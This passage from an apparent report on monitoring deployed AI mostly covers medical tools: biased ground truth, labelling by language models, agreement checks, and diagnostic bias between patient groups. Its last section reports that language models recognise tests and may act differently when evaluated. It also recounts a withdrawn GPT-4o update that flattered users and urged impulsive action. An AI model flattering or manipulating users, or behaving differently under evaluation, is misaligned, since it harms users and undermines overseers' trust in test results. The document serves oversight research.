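Hospitals can avoid some of this work by using records they already keep to find the right answers. One method is to wait a year, then count a miss for each unflagged patient who has since been diagnosed. This assumes that the diagnosis reaches the hospital's records and that the disease was visible on the original scan. A tumour that grew later would wrongly count as a miss. The method is also slow to detect a decline. If the tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% in January, the hospital would not have its first complete result until the following January. By then, the tool would have missed 1,200 more patients than it would have at 90%.

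Radiology reports arrive within hours or days, and they cover unflagged scans as well as flagged ones. But using them as ground truth assumes that the radiologist is right and did not rely on the tool. If a hospital's radiologists wrongly dismiss 90 of the tool's 900 correct flags and overlook all 100 cases that the tool misses, their reports will record disease in 810 patients, all of whom the tool flagged. The tool's sensitivity measured against those reports is 100%, while its true sensitivity is 90%.

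Letting radiologists see the tool's result before they write their reports can also cause incorporation bias, where the result under test influences the supposed right answer. A radiologist who trusts the tool may look less carefully at a scan it didn't flag, and the report will then appear to confirm that the tool was right. The hospital can reduce this bias by having radiologists read a random sample of scans without seeing the tool's output.

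### Labels from language models

Reports are free text, so someone must turn each one into a yes or no before the hospital can count anything. Flanders and colleagues tested whether language models could do this to help evaluate a commercial Viz.ai tool that detects intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull). They collected 29,766 head CT scans from 14 hospitals, taken between July 2024 and April 2025. Eight open-source models and GPT-4o read the concluding section of each report and recorded whether it described a haemorrhage. They then combined the models' answers in several ways and used each resulting set of labels to measure the tool's performance.

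| Source of the labels | Tool's sensitivity | Tool's positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Three best models | 53% | 62% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51% | 59% |
| At least five of all nine models | 50% | 71% |
| At least four of the eight open-source models | 46% | 74% |

The choice of labelling models alone changed the tool's measured sensitivity by seven percentage points, more than the five-point tolerance margin in the hospital's plan. A hospital that replaced its labelling model could therefore measure a decline even though the tool had not changed.

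All four sensitivity figures may also be too low, because false labels have a large effect when a disease is rare. Suppose a language model labels all 1,000 of the hospital's diseased patients correctly but wrongly labels 2% of the 9,000 healthy ones as diseased. That adds 180 false cases, of which the tool would have flagged only about 18. The tool's measured sensitivity would be 918 / 1,180, or 78%, instead of 90%. A hospital can correct for this if it knows the labelling model's error rates, but it needs human-checked reports to estimate them.

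Two radiologists checked 1,726 of the reports by hand and set aside 236 (14%) as ambiguous or incomplete. On the other 1,490, Llama 3.3, the best open-source model, was right 79% of the time and GPT-4o 78%. The smallest model was right 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. Some errors occurred because the instructions did not tell the models to exclude bleeding under the scalp. The models often recorded it as bleeding inside the skull, and voting cannot correct an error when most of them make it.

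Flanders and colleagues conclude that an ensemble, a group of models whose answers are combined, is more reliable than a single model. Their evidence is weak. The ensembles' labels agreed slightly more closely with the Viz.ai tool than GPT-4o's did, but labels that repeated the tool's mistakes would also agree with it more closely. On the human-checked reports, the eight-model consensus was right only 65% of the time, well below the best single models. This comparison is biased against the consensus, because the radiologists mostly checked reports on which the consensus and the tool had disagreed. A random sample of human-checked reports would allow a fairer comparison.

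Flanders and colleagues also describe a larger study in which Rohren and colleagues used GPT-4o to read reports on 332,809 head CT scans. GPT-4o performed very well on the 200 scans they checked by hand, but all 200 came from scans that the haemorrhage detector had flagged. The check therefore could not measure how often GPT-4o mislabelled reports on the 96% of scans that the detector had not flagged.

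Newer language models probably read reports more accurately than these did, but they cannot detect a haemorrhage that the radiologist never mentioned. The method is attracting public money. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, September 2026) describes an FDA contract for a "jury" of language models that will evaluate AI-written radiology reports across a million examinations.

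### Agreement with independent models

A hospital can also compare the tool with other models that read the same scans. Once those models exist, the comparison gives an immediate result without a report or biopsy. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) describe one version, the Ensembled Monitoring Model, in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*. They trained five models on 18,370 public head CT scans, then counted how many of the five agreed with a commercial haemorrhage detector on each new scan. They did this without access to the commercial product's inner workings.

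They tested the method on 2,919 scans, of which 1,315 showed a haemorrhage.

| | Detector right | Detector wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the detector | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement was therefore a useful warning that the detector might be wrong. But in 138 of its 592 errors, nearly a quarter, all five models made the same mistake. The detector missed 532 of the 1,315 haemorrhages, and all five models also missed 117 of those. The shared errors typically involved very small haemorrhages or features that closely resembled a haemorrhage. Fang and colleagues warn that complete agreement on a wrong answer could give doctors false confidence.

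Shared errors also make agreement an unsafe basis for estimating accuracy. Suppose a tool and a checking model are each right on 90% of scans. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of scans and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. A hospital that knew the checking model's accuracy could work backwards from 82% to the tool's 90%. But if half of each model's errors fall on the same scans, the two agree on 90% of scans, and the same calculation would put the tool's accuracy at 100%.

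Models trained on similar data are likely to share errors, and Fang and colleagues do not know whether the commercial detector was trained on the same public scans as their five models. They suggest tracking agreement over time, since a sudden change could indicate drift. This would work if a new scanner affected the models differently, but not if it caused the same errors in all of them.

The method was also least helpful for scans the detector had not flagged, which is where the hospital most lacks information. Fang and colleagues estimated what would happen if radiologists reviewed the results that the five models put in doubt and always reached the right answer. When 5% of scans showed a haemorrhage, reviewing doubtful flags improved the accuracy of flagged results by a relative 38%, with very few unnecessary reviews. For unflagged scans, the improvement was only 0.4%, and 1.4% of cases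 were reviewed unnecessarily.

### Accuracy estimated from the tool's own confidence

If a tool's scores are well calibrated, the hospital can estimate the tool's accuracy without biopsy results, because adding up the scores of a group of patients gives the expected number of cases among them. Suppose each of the 1,800 flagged scans has a score of 50%, and the 8,200 unflagged ones have an average score of 1.22%. The hospital would expect about 900 cases among the flagged scans and 100 among the unflagged ones, so the tool's estimated sensitivity is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%.

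The estimate fails when the scores stop matching the real risks, and monitoring exists largely to detect such changes. Suppose a software update on the scanner alters the images of 100 diseased patients, and their scores fall from 50% to 1%. The tool now flags 800 diseased patients and misses 200, so its true sensitivity is 80%. But the scores add up to 850 for the flagged scans and 101 for the unflagged ones, so the estimated sensitivity is still 89%.

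The method is safest under pure covariate shift, when any given scan carries the same risk of disease as before. Dolin and colleagues note that this assumption is usually impossible to verify without explicit testing. That testing requires the confirmed diagnoses that the method was supposed to replace. If a small random audit shows that the scores are still calibrated, the hospital can rely on them with more confidence until the next audit.

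### What Utah's review schedule can prove

Utah is using a schedule of human reviews to decide how much independence to give an AI system, made by Nolla Health, that prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. The one-year pilot began on 5 October 2026. The AI can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin and cannot treat severe acne.

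| Stage | Physician review | Highest error rate compatible with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Before the AI issues each prescription | 3% |
| Next 500 or so | After the AI has issued the prescription | 0.6% |
| Later patients | A sample of prescriptions | 3% for every 100 reviewed, 0.3% for 1,000 |

The percentages come from the rule of three, and they hold only if reviewers recognise every error and later patients resemble earlier ones. Even if reviewers found no errors in the first stage, 3 in every 100 patients could still receive a wrong prescription.

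Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, physicians and the AI must agree in at least 95% of cases before an AI prescribing pilot can move to lighter review. Agreement in 95 of 100 cases would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 11%. Nolla Health reports an agreement rate above 96% in earlier real-world cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Physicians' preferences vary, so a disagreement isn't always an error by the AI. Physicians can also agree with a wrong prescription, especially if they have already seen the AI's recommendation.

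The state also requires that the AI miss no "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy for which it must block the prescription or refer the patient to a physician. Meeting this requirement is stronger evidence when more such patients apply. If 1 in 100 applicants were pregnant, the first 600 would include about six. Handling all six correctly would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39%. Nolla Health could learn much more by testing the system on several hundred simulated applications from pregnant patients, although real patients may describe their circumstances less clearly.

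Accounts of the last stage differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly reviews of a sample, whereas the Utah Office of AI Policy specifies monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions, with a full review of any reported harm or clinical disagreement. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and one each month contained a dangerous error, physicians reviewing a random 10% would have only a 47% chance of seeing at least one of these errors within six months. A sample of this size can show that the overall error rate remains low, but the state will depend mainly on patients, pharmacists and physicians to report rare, serious errors.

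## Diagnostic bias and how monitoring finds it

Diagnostic bias is a systematic difference between groups of patients in how often a diagnostic system errs. The hospital's scan-reading tool could meet its benchmark for patients as a whole and still have this bias. If it flags 90% of diseased patients in most of the hospital's population but only 75% in one ethnic minority, it misses the disease two and a half times as often in that minority.

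A difference in how many patients the tool flags does not show bias, because the disease may be more common in one group. Suppose the disease appears in 20% of one group's scans and 10% of another's. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups will flag 26% of scans in the first and 18% in the second, even though its error rate is 10% in both.

Unequal access to care is a separate problem from diagnostic bias. Patients in a poor district may wait a year longer for a scan, or never get one, and come to harm as a result. The tool's error rates will not show this, because they cover only people who had a scan. Biased ground truth, where the diagnoses treated as correct are wrong more often for one group, is harder to separate from diagnostic bias. It can create a false gap in error rates between groups or hide a real one.

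### Measures of bias and why they conflict

A hospital can compare groups by sensitivity, by false-positive rate (the share of healthy people the tool flags) or by calibration. A calibration gap means the same risk score corresponds to a higher actual risk in one group than in another. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* (2025) gives the usual names for two fairness standards. "Equal opportunity" requires equal sensitivity across groups, and "equalised odds" also requires equal specificity. Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive value, so that flagged people are equally likely to have the condition in every group.

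The right measure depends on the harm each type of error causes. *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups* (2024) describes a model whose warnings prompt doctors to talk with cancer patients about their goals for care. An unnecessary conversation does little harm, so the team prioritized equal sensitivity over equal false-positive rates. If a false alarm led to surgery instead, equal false-positive rates would matter more.

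Hospitals have to choose because they generally cannot close every gap at once when disease rates differ. Rearranging the formula for positive predictive value (PPV) shows why:

False-positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − PPV) / PPV × prevalence / (1 − prevalence)

In a group where 10% have the disease, a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a PPV of 50% has a false-positive rate of 10%. In a group where 20% have it, the same sensitivity and PPV give a false-positive rate of 22.5%. If the hospital instead held the false-positive rate at 10% in both groups, the PPV would be 50% in the first and 69% in the second. The hospital could equalise all three measures only if the disease were equally common in both groups or the tool never raised a false alarm.

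Calibration also conflicts with equal error rates. Suppose a tool flags suspicious scans, which carry a 60% risk of disease, and leaves the rest, which carry a 5% risk, unflagged. Each patient group has 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious scans | 200 | 100 |
| Other scans | 800 | 900 |
| Diseased patients flagged | 120 of 160 (75%) | 60 of 105 (57%) |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 of 840 (10%) | 40 of 895 (4%) |

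The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but the tool misses a larger share of diseased patients in group B, where the disease is rarer, and raises fewer false alarms there.

A model that predicts cardiovascular risk from Jordanian health records shows a similar conflict. *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the model's calibration was acceptable in both sexes. At a single threshold, however, sensitivity was 76% in women and 90% in men, while specificity was 80% in women and 49% in men. The threshold explains only part of the difference, because the model also ranked men's risk less accurately (area under the curve of 0.76, compared with 0.85 for women).

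### How an average hides a gap

Suppose the minority group makes up 8% of the hospital's patients, and the disease is as common in it as elsewhere. Of the month's 1,000 diseased patients, 80 belong to the group. The tool flags 60 of them (75%) and 828 of the other 920 (90%), so its overall sensitivity is 88.8%. This is above the 85% at which the hospital's plan requires an investigation. The tool's sensitivity in the group could fall to 28% before the overall figure dropped below 85%.

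The hospital therefore needs to measure the tool's sensitivity separately for the group, but it may have few cases to work with. If it confirms the diagnosis for a random one in five of all patients, it will find about 16 diseased patients in the group each month. If the tool flagged 12 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 75%, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 93%. The tool could then be working as well in this group as in any other, or it could be missing half of the group's diseased patients.

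More cases narrow the interval, as the following table shows for a tool that flags 75% of them.

| Source of cases | Diseased patients in the group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One month's audit | 16 | 48% to 93% |
| Three months' audits | 48 | 60% to 86% |
| One month, checking everyone in the group | 80 | 64% to 84% |
| Twelve months' audits, or one month's at twelve similar hospitals | 192 | 68% to 81% |

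Pooling results over several months delays detection. In a year, the tool would miss 240 diseased patients in the group, compared with 96 if it worked as well for them as for other patients. Pooling results across hospitals is faster, but if the cause is a scanner that only one hospital uses, results from the others will make the gap look smaller.

Oversampling means checking a larger share of the small group. An audit of one patient in five covers 2,000 patients a month, 160 of them from the small group. For the same effort, the hospital could check all 800 patients in that group and 1,200 of the other 9,200. As in any stratified audit, it would then have to weight the results by group size to calculate overall sensitivity.

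Hospitals should also choose the groups in advance, to limit false alarms from repeated testing. Staff can still follow up an unexpected gap, but they should confirm it on new patients before acting on it. Dolin and colleagues describe finding the group most affected by a decline in performance as an open problem.

Small numbers were a problem in a recent test at a Philadelphia hospital. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts emergencies such as cardiac arrest in a children's intensive care unit, running it on live data for 90 days without showing its alerts to staff. The model gave advance warning of 83% of emergencies among White patients and 57% among Black patients. This difference had a p-value of 0.07, and the article states that the model "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups".

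That conclusion is too strong. Combining the published intervals for the two groups gives a rough interval of zero to 52 percentage points for the gap, so the data do not rule out a very serious bias. The 99 emergencies also occurred in only 62 patients, 15 of them Black, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. Tweedy and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that their fairness tests had limited statistical power and call for a longer deployment.

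### Evidence from chest X-rays

Much of the evidence on bias in medical imaging comes from chest X-rays, because hospitals have released large collections of them. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained image classifiers on three US collections and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They measured how often each model labelled a sick patient as having no disease, using the same threshold for all patients.

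In the Boston collection, the model was more likely to underdiagnose women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It underdiagnosed Hispanic women more often than White women. Only this collection had data on race and insurance. The pattern for women and younger patients was similar in the Stanford collection, but in the third collection the model underdiagnosed men and people over 80 most. That collection came from a research hospital that selects patients for the illnesses it studies, and contained few images of people over 80.

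Groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues take this as a sign that the models selectively labelled some groups as healthy, since random errors would have raised both rates. But a single threshold can produce the same pattern when disease is rarer in one group, as it did for group B above. Young patients in these collections were much less likely to be ill. Among patients labelled healthy, women were less likely than men to be ill, and the young were less likely than the old, which reverses the apparent direction of the bias.

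Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues respond that equal underdiagnosis rates are still desirable, because a sick patient who goes untreated is harmed whatever the cause. This is a good reason to treat the gap as a problem, but the remedy still depends on the cause. A different threshold may help if disease is rarer in the group, but not if the model performs poorly on that group's images.

Newer vision-language models still show diagnostic bias. They learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, without a separate disease label for each image, so in theory they might inherit less bias from human labelling. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested one, CheXzero, on five X-ray collections from the US, Spain and Vietnam. On 666 images that three radiologists had also read, CheXzero was about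 as accurate as the radiologists or better for the three conditions the paper highlights, but its miss rates differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did.

Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings, such as nodules, on the Spanish images. For 31 of them, the miss rates for men and women differed by more than five percentage points. The largest difference, 24 points, was for multiple nodules, but only 102 images showed them. With about 50 images from each sex, chance alone would often produce a gap of more than five points, so fewer than 31 findings probably have a real gap. The comparison with radiologists is stronger evidence because it uses the same images for the model and the radiologists.

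The team also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations of the X-rays. It distinguished Black patients from others with an area under the curve of 0.78, while radiologists did barely better than chance. A model can therefore encode a patient's race even when race is not one of its inputs.

### When the right answer is itself biased

The best-known case of biased ground truth is an algorithm that allocated care rather than diagnosing disease. US health systems used it to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Correcting the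 disparity would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. But health systems spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because poverty and distrust kept many from seeking care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' need.

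Monitoring the algorithm against cost would have shown almost no bias. In the top 5% of scores, the following year's costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score only because they compared the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. The vendor confirmed the finding on 3.7 million patients. When the researchers and the vendor changed the prediction target to an index of health and cost, this excess fell by 84%.

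The hospital could make a similar mistake if it used radiologists' reports as ground truth. The tool misses 20 of the 80 diseased patients in the minority group. If radiologists also overlook 15 of those 20, the reports will record only 65 diseased patients, of whom the tool flagged 60. The tool's measured sensitivity in the group will be 92%, and the gap will disappear from the monthly results.

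Medical instruments can introduce the same kind of error. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* (2026) cites research showing that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, are less accurate for some racial groups and can miss dangerously low oxygen. If a hospital checked an AI warning system against oximeter readings, it would count some correct warnings as false alarms and overlook some cases where the system failed to warn. A laboratory blood test would be a better reference, at least for a sample of patients.

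### Gaps that open after launch

A model that treats groups equally at launch may later stop doing so. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, call this fairness drift. They studied models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, using data on 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained the models on data from 2013, then measured their performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

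The accuracy gap between men and women grew in all three models. In the pneumonia model, accuracy also declined faster for Black patients than for White patients. The team then tested a common remedy, recalibrating a model whenever its risk estimates drifted for patients as a whole. Recalibration returned the gap between the sexes to near its original size in the readmission model, reduced its growth in the mortality model and made no difference to it in the pneumonia model. It improved the pneumonia model's accuracy for both Black and White patients but did not close the gap between them.

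Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men but not for women, which narrowed the gap between them and made the model look fairer. Recalibration helped men more, which kept the gap from narrowing. Women accounted for only about 9% of the operations, so men's results dominated the updates. A smaller gap can therefore mean that the model is getting worse for the group it served better, and hospitals should track each group's error rate as well as the difference.

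### How rarely live monitoring finds a gap

Researchers found all of these gaps by analysing stored data. Although the care-allocation algorithm was already in use across the US, outside researchers discovered its bias in past records, not through routine monitoring.

Published examples of monitoring that found performance gaps between groups in live use are very rare, partly because few people look. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) examined 45 prominent articles on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19 and found that none evaluated fairness metrics. A September 2026 review, *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, found that equity was rarely a primary concern. It cautions that when studies do not report results by group, performance across groups is unknown and should not be assumed equal.

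Some live evaluations report results by patient group. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's updated sepsis model at four US health systems and found that, across groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity, its performance closely followed how common sepsis was in each group. The model may still have missed a larger share of cases in some groups than in others, because this pattern can produce unequal error rates.

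The UK's experience with DERM, an AI tool that checks images of skin lesions for cancer, shows how hard it can be to establish whether a tool is biased, even when it is widely used. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025) combined six studies of such tools and found an average area under the curve of 0.89 for lighter skin and 0.82 for darker skin. The choice of threshold cannot explain this difference, because the area under the curve does not depend on a particular threshold.

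*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde et al., 2023) covers 8,571 lesions that DERM assessed at two English hospital trusts. Only 94 were on patients with the two darkest skin types on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which is based on how skin reacts to sunlight. The 94 included one basal cell carcinoma, one very early cancer and one precancerous lesion, and DERM correctly referred all three. A tool that caught only half of such lesions would still have a one in eight chance of catching all three.

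The data on benign lesions are more informative. DERM correctly cleared 39 of the 88 benign lesions on the darkest skin, or 44%. Overall, the first version of DERM cleared 41% to 49% of benign lesions and the second cleared 70% to 73%. About two-thirds of the lesions on the darkest skin went through the second version, so if skin colour had made no difference, DERM should have cleared about 57 of the 88. The shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance. The lesions may have differed in other ways, but patients with the darkest skin appear to have had more unnecessary referrals.

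Low cancer rates make it hard to test a product's sensitivity before it goes on sale. In *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*, a clinical study of DERM, only 2.2% of participants had one of the three darkest skin types, and nobody with the two darkest had skin cancer. The study suggests that a robust evaluation may be possible only through post-market surveillance, which can include far more patients.

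### Groups that monitoring overlooks

A hospital cannot compare an AI system's performance across groups it has not recorded. At the Birmingham trust, staff had not recorded skin type for 63% of the lesions assessed by the first version of DERM and 35% of those assessed by the second. About 100,000 images in the Boston X-ray collection lacked data on race because the hospital had collected it only for patients admitted to intensive care. The Jordanian records contained neither ethnicity nor socioeconomic status, so researchers could compare only men and women. Missing records can also distort a comparison if staff are more likely to record skin type when a lesion looks worrying.

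Broad categories may hide the characteristic that matters. For example, race is a poor substitute for skin colour when the error comes from a camera. NICE advises the health service in England on which treatments and devices to use. Its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) recommends that hospitals ideally measure skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which measures the light skin reflects.

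Some important groups are defined by equipment or operator. Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, point out that the performance of AI for heart scans can depend on the scanner's manufacturer, and the performance of AI for ultrasound on the operator's technique. These groups can overlap with demographic ones. If most of the hospital's minority patients attend a clinic with an old scanner, the tool's lower sensitivity for them may come from the scanner and affect everyone scanned there. The hospital can check by comparing the tool's sensitivity for minority patients and other patients on the same scanner.

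Poor performance in groups defined by more than one trait, such as older women, is easy to miss because differences can cancel out in breakdowns by a single trait. Suppose a tool's sensitivity is 85% for older women and younger men, and 95% for younger women and older men. If the four groups contain equal numbers of diseased patients, sensitivity will be exactly 90% for women, men, older patients and younger patients. Only a breakdown by age and sex together would show the difference.

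However, dividing patients by several characteristics at once leaves few cases in each group. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups create 40 combinations, and the hospital's monthly audit finds about 200 diseased patients, an average of five per combination. The hospital would do better to monitor a few combinations that earlier studies raise concerns about, and to read individual missed cases for signs of problems in others.

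### Responding to a gap

Before looking at the results, the hospital needs to decide how large a gap it will accept. The cancer-mortality study required fairness ratios between racial groups to stay between 0.80 and 1.25. Under that rule, the scan-reading tool's sensitivity ratio would pass at 0.83 (75% divided by 90%), but its ratio for missed cases would fail at 2.5 (25% divided by 10%). Both ratios describe the same patients, so the hospital should base its limit on the error that causes the harm.

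Retraining is the most direct remedy if the model reads one group's scans poorly or learned from a bad label. It worked well in the researchers' tests of the care-allocation algorithm because the problem was the choice of label. But the vendor needs enough confirmed cases from the affected group to retrain the model. A new version may also introduce errors elsewhere, so the hospital must test it on every group before using it.

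A model adjusted to remove bias on one measure may still be biased on another. *Preparing for the bedside* (2024) compared five ways to adjust a model that predicts postpartum depression. The chosen version narrowed the gap in error rates between White and non-White patients, but it still flagged the two groups at different rates at one academic medical centre. The groups may differ in how often they develop the condition, so the different rates are not necessarily a failure.

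Setting a separate threshold for the affected group is faster. Suppose a lower threshold raised the tool's sensitivity in the minority group from 75% to 90% but cut its specificity there from 90% to 75%. Each month, the tool would find 12 more of the group's diseased patients and raise 108 more false alarms. This may be worthwhile if the next step is a second look at the scan, but less so if it is a biopsy.

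Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raise several objections to setting separate thresholds for different patient groups. The hospital must know each patient's group, although people may describe their race differently at different times. It cannot set a reliable threshold for a group with few cases, and combining characteristics multiplies the number of thresholds. Equalising both sensitivity and specificity may require deliberately making the tool worse for some patients. These objections are much weaker for technical groups. Researchers in the Scottish breast screening study used a different threshold for each version of a scanner's software, which requires no judgement about a patient's identity.

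The hospital could also stop using the tool for the affected group. Suppose radiologists using the tool dismiss one in ten of its correct flags and find none of the cases it misses, while radiologists working without it catch 78% of diseased patients in every group.

| Diseased patients caught each month | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Minority group (80) | 54 | 62 |
| Everyone else (920) | 745 | 718 |
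| Total | 799 | 780 |

The tool helps patients overall but harms the minority, so the hospital should have radiologists read that group's scans without it. But if radiologists alone would catch only 48 of the 80 patients, withdrawing the tool would lead to six more missed diagnoses in the group each month. The hospital therefore needs a human benchmark for each group.

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that builds such a response into monitoring. The platform, installed at six Canadian hospitals, tracks performance gaps by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and scanning protocol. If a gap exceeds its limit, the model goes back to running with its results hidden from doctors while the team retests it. If the problem persists, the hospital returns to an earlier version. This protects patients only if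 the earlier version was fairer, so the hospital needs results by group for old versions too.

NICE chose a partial restriction for DERM, recommending that a healthcare professional review the results for people with black or brown skin during a three-year period of evidence gathering. NHS England gives similar advice in *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, although it considers DERM's performance so far to be similar in these patients and others. Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, calls this position "cautious but understandable" in *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*. The company says nothing suggests that DERM performs worse on darker skin, and that it simply has less data there because only 0.5% of UK skin cancers occur in Black and Asian patients. The 2023 counts support this only for missed cancers, where there is too little evidence to show a difference either way, and they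 suggest a gap in false alarms.

Human review also has drawbacks. When dermatologists checked every patient whom DERM's second version would have discharged in Birmingham, they overturned 40% of the discharges, but none of the patients had skin cancer. If reviewers are just as cautious with darker skin, patients with darker skin will have more hospital assessments than others and benefit less from DERM's time saving. The restriction also depends on staff recording skin type, because a patient whose skin type is missing may be discharged without the review and will not count towards the evidence that could justify lifting the restriction.

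## Monitoring language models in everyday use

No biopsy can settle whether a chatbot's reply was safe, so companies have leaned heavily on benchmark tests before release. Treating a good score on a safety benchmark test as evidence of safe use depends on three premises:

1. The requests in the test resemble those that people really send.
2. The model behaves the same way in the test as in use.
3. The system that people use is the one the company tested.

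If all three were true, a model that gave unsafe replies to 1% of test requests would also give them to about 1% of real requests, but in practice each of the three is often false.

### From test scores to real use

OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from real conversations that earlier models handled badly. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company made these tests difficult on purpose, and their error rates do not represent average production traffic (users' real requests to a deployed system and its replies).

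A hard test could still show which of two models is safer if the model that fails more often on hard requests also fails more often on ordinary ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked this at OpenAI for nine kinds of disallowed content and four successive GPT-5 models. In 13 comparisons, the rate of disallowed content in production traffic rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The failure rate on the hard tests moved in the same direction in only 7 of them. Four of the 13 comparisons are shown here.

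| Change of model | Type of content | Unsafe replies in the test | Unsafe replies per 100,000 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Hate | 15.9% → 2.1% | 38.0 → 17.8 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Violent wrongdoing | 1.8% → 4.1% | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | 53.0 → 88.7 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Extremism | 0% → 0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |

Three of the six wrong results were for extremism, because every model had a perfect score on that test, so it could not detect a change in such a rare failure. The hate test correctly showed an improvement but overstated it, with a fall of 87% compared with 53% in production.

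The second premise is also doubtful. Recent models show signs of recognising tests, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each group of tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The obvious clues included exam-style questions. A model that can recognise a test will not necessarily behave better in one, but a company cannot assume that it behaves the same way in tests and in everyday use.

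The third premise fails because the model is only part of the product. OpenAI runs its tests of disallowed content without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT, so users may be safer than the scores suggest. Other components can make the product less safe. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes worsened its tendency to flatter and agree. A test that starts every conversation without memory would miss this. The product also changes under the same name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o during its first year in ChatGPT.

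Failure rates can change even between such updates. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in failure rates while a model was in service was larger than the median change from one model to the next. They caution that OpenAI had adjusted the models' standing instructions during those periods, which may explain part of the variation. Whatever the cause, the product people use weeks after release may behave differently from the one the company tested.

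### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in its tests, then withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

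The update had generally done well in OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test that measured sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the positive results from users.

Those results were a poor guide because people often enjoy being agreed with. OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It then judged the finished model partly by similar ratings, and a model that had learned to please its raters would tend to do well on them.

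Monitoring after release worked better. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched early use, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it had concluded something was wrong, and that night changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was fast compared with medical AI, where a hospital may wait months for enough confirmed cases. But the update had already reached all of ChatGPT's GPT-4o users, and OpenAI's account doesn't include an estimate of how many conversations it affected.

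OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when its numerical results look good. Such tests would catch a repeat of the same failure but not necessarily an unfamiliar one, so companies also need to examine production traffic.

### Estimating a failure rate from production traffic

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. It could proceed as follows.

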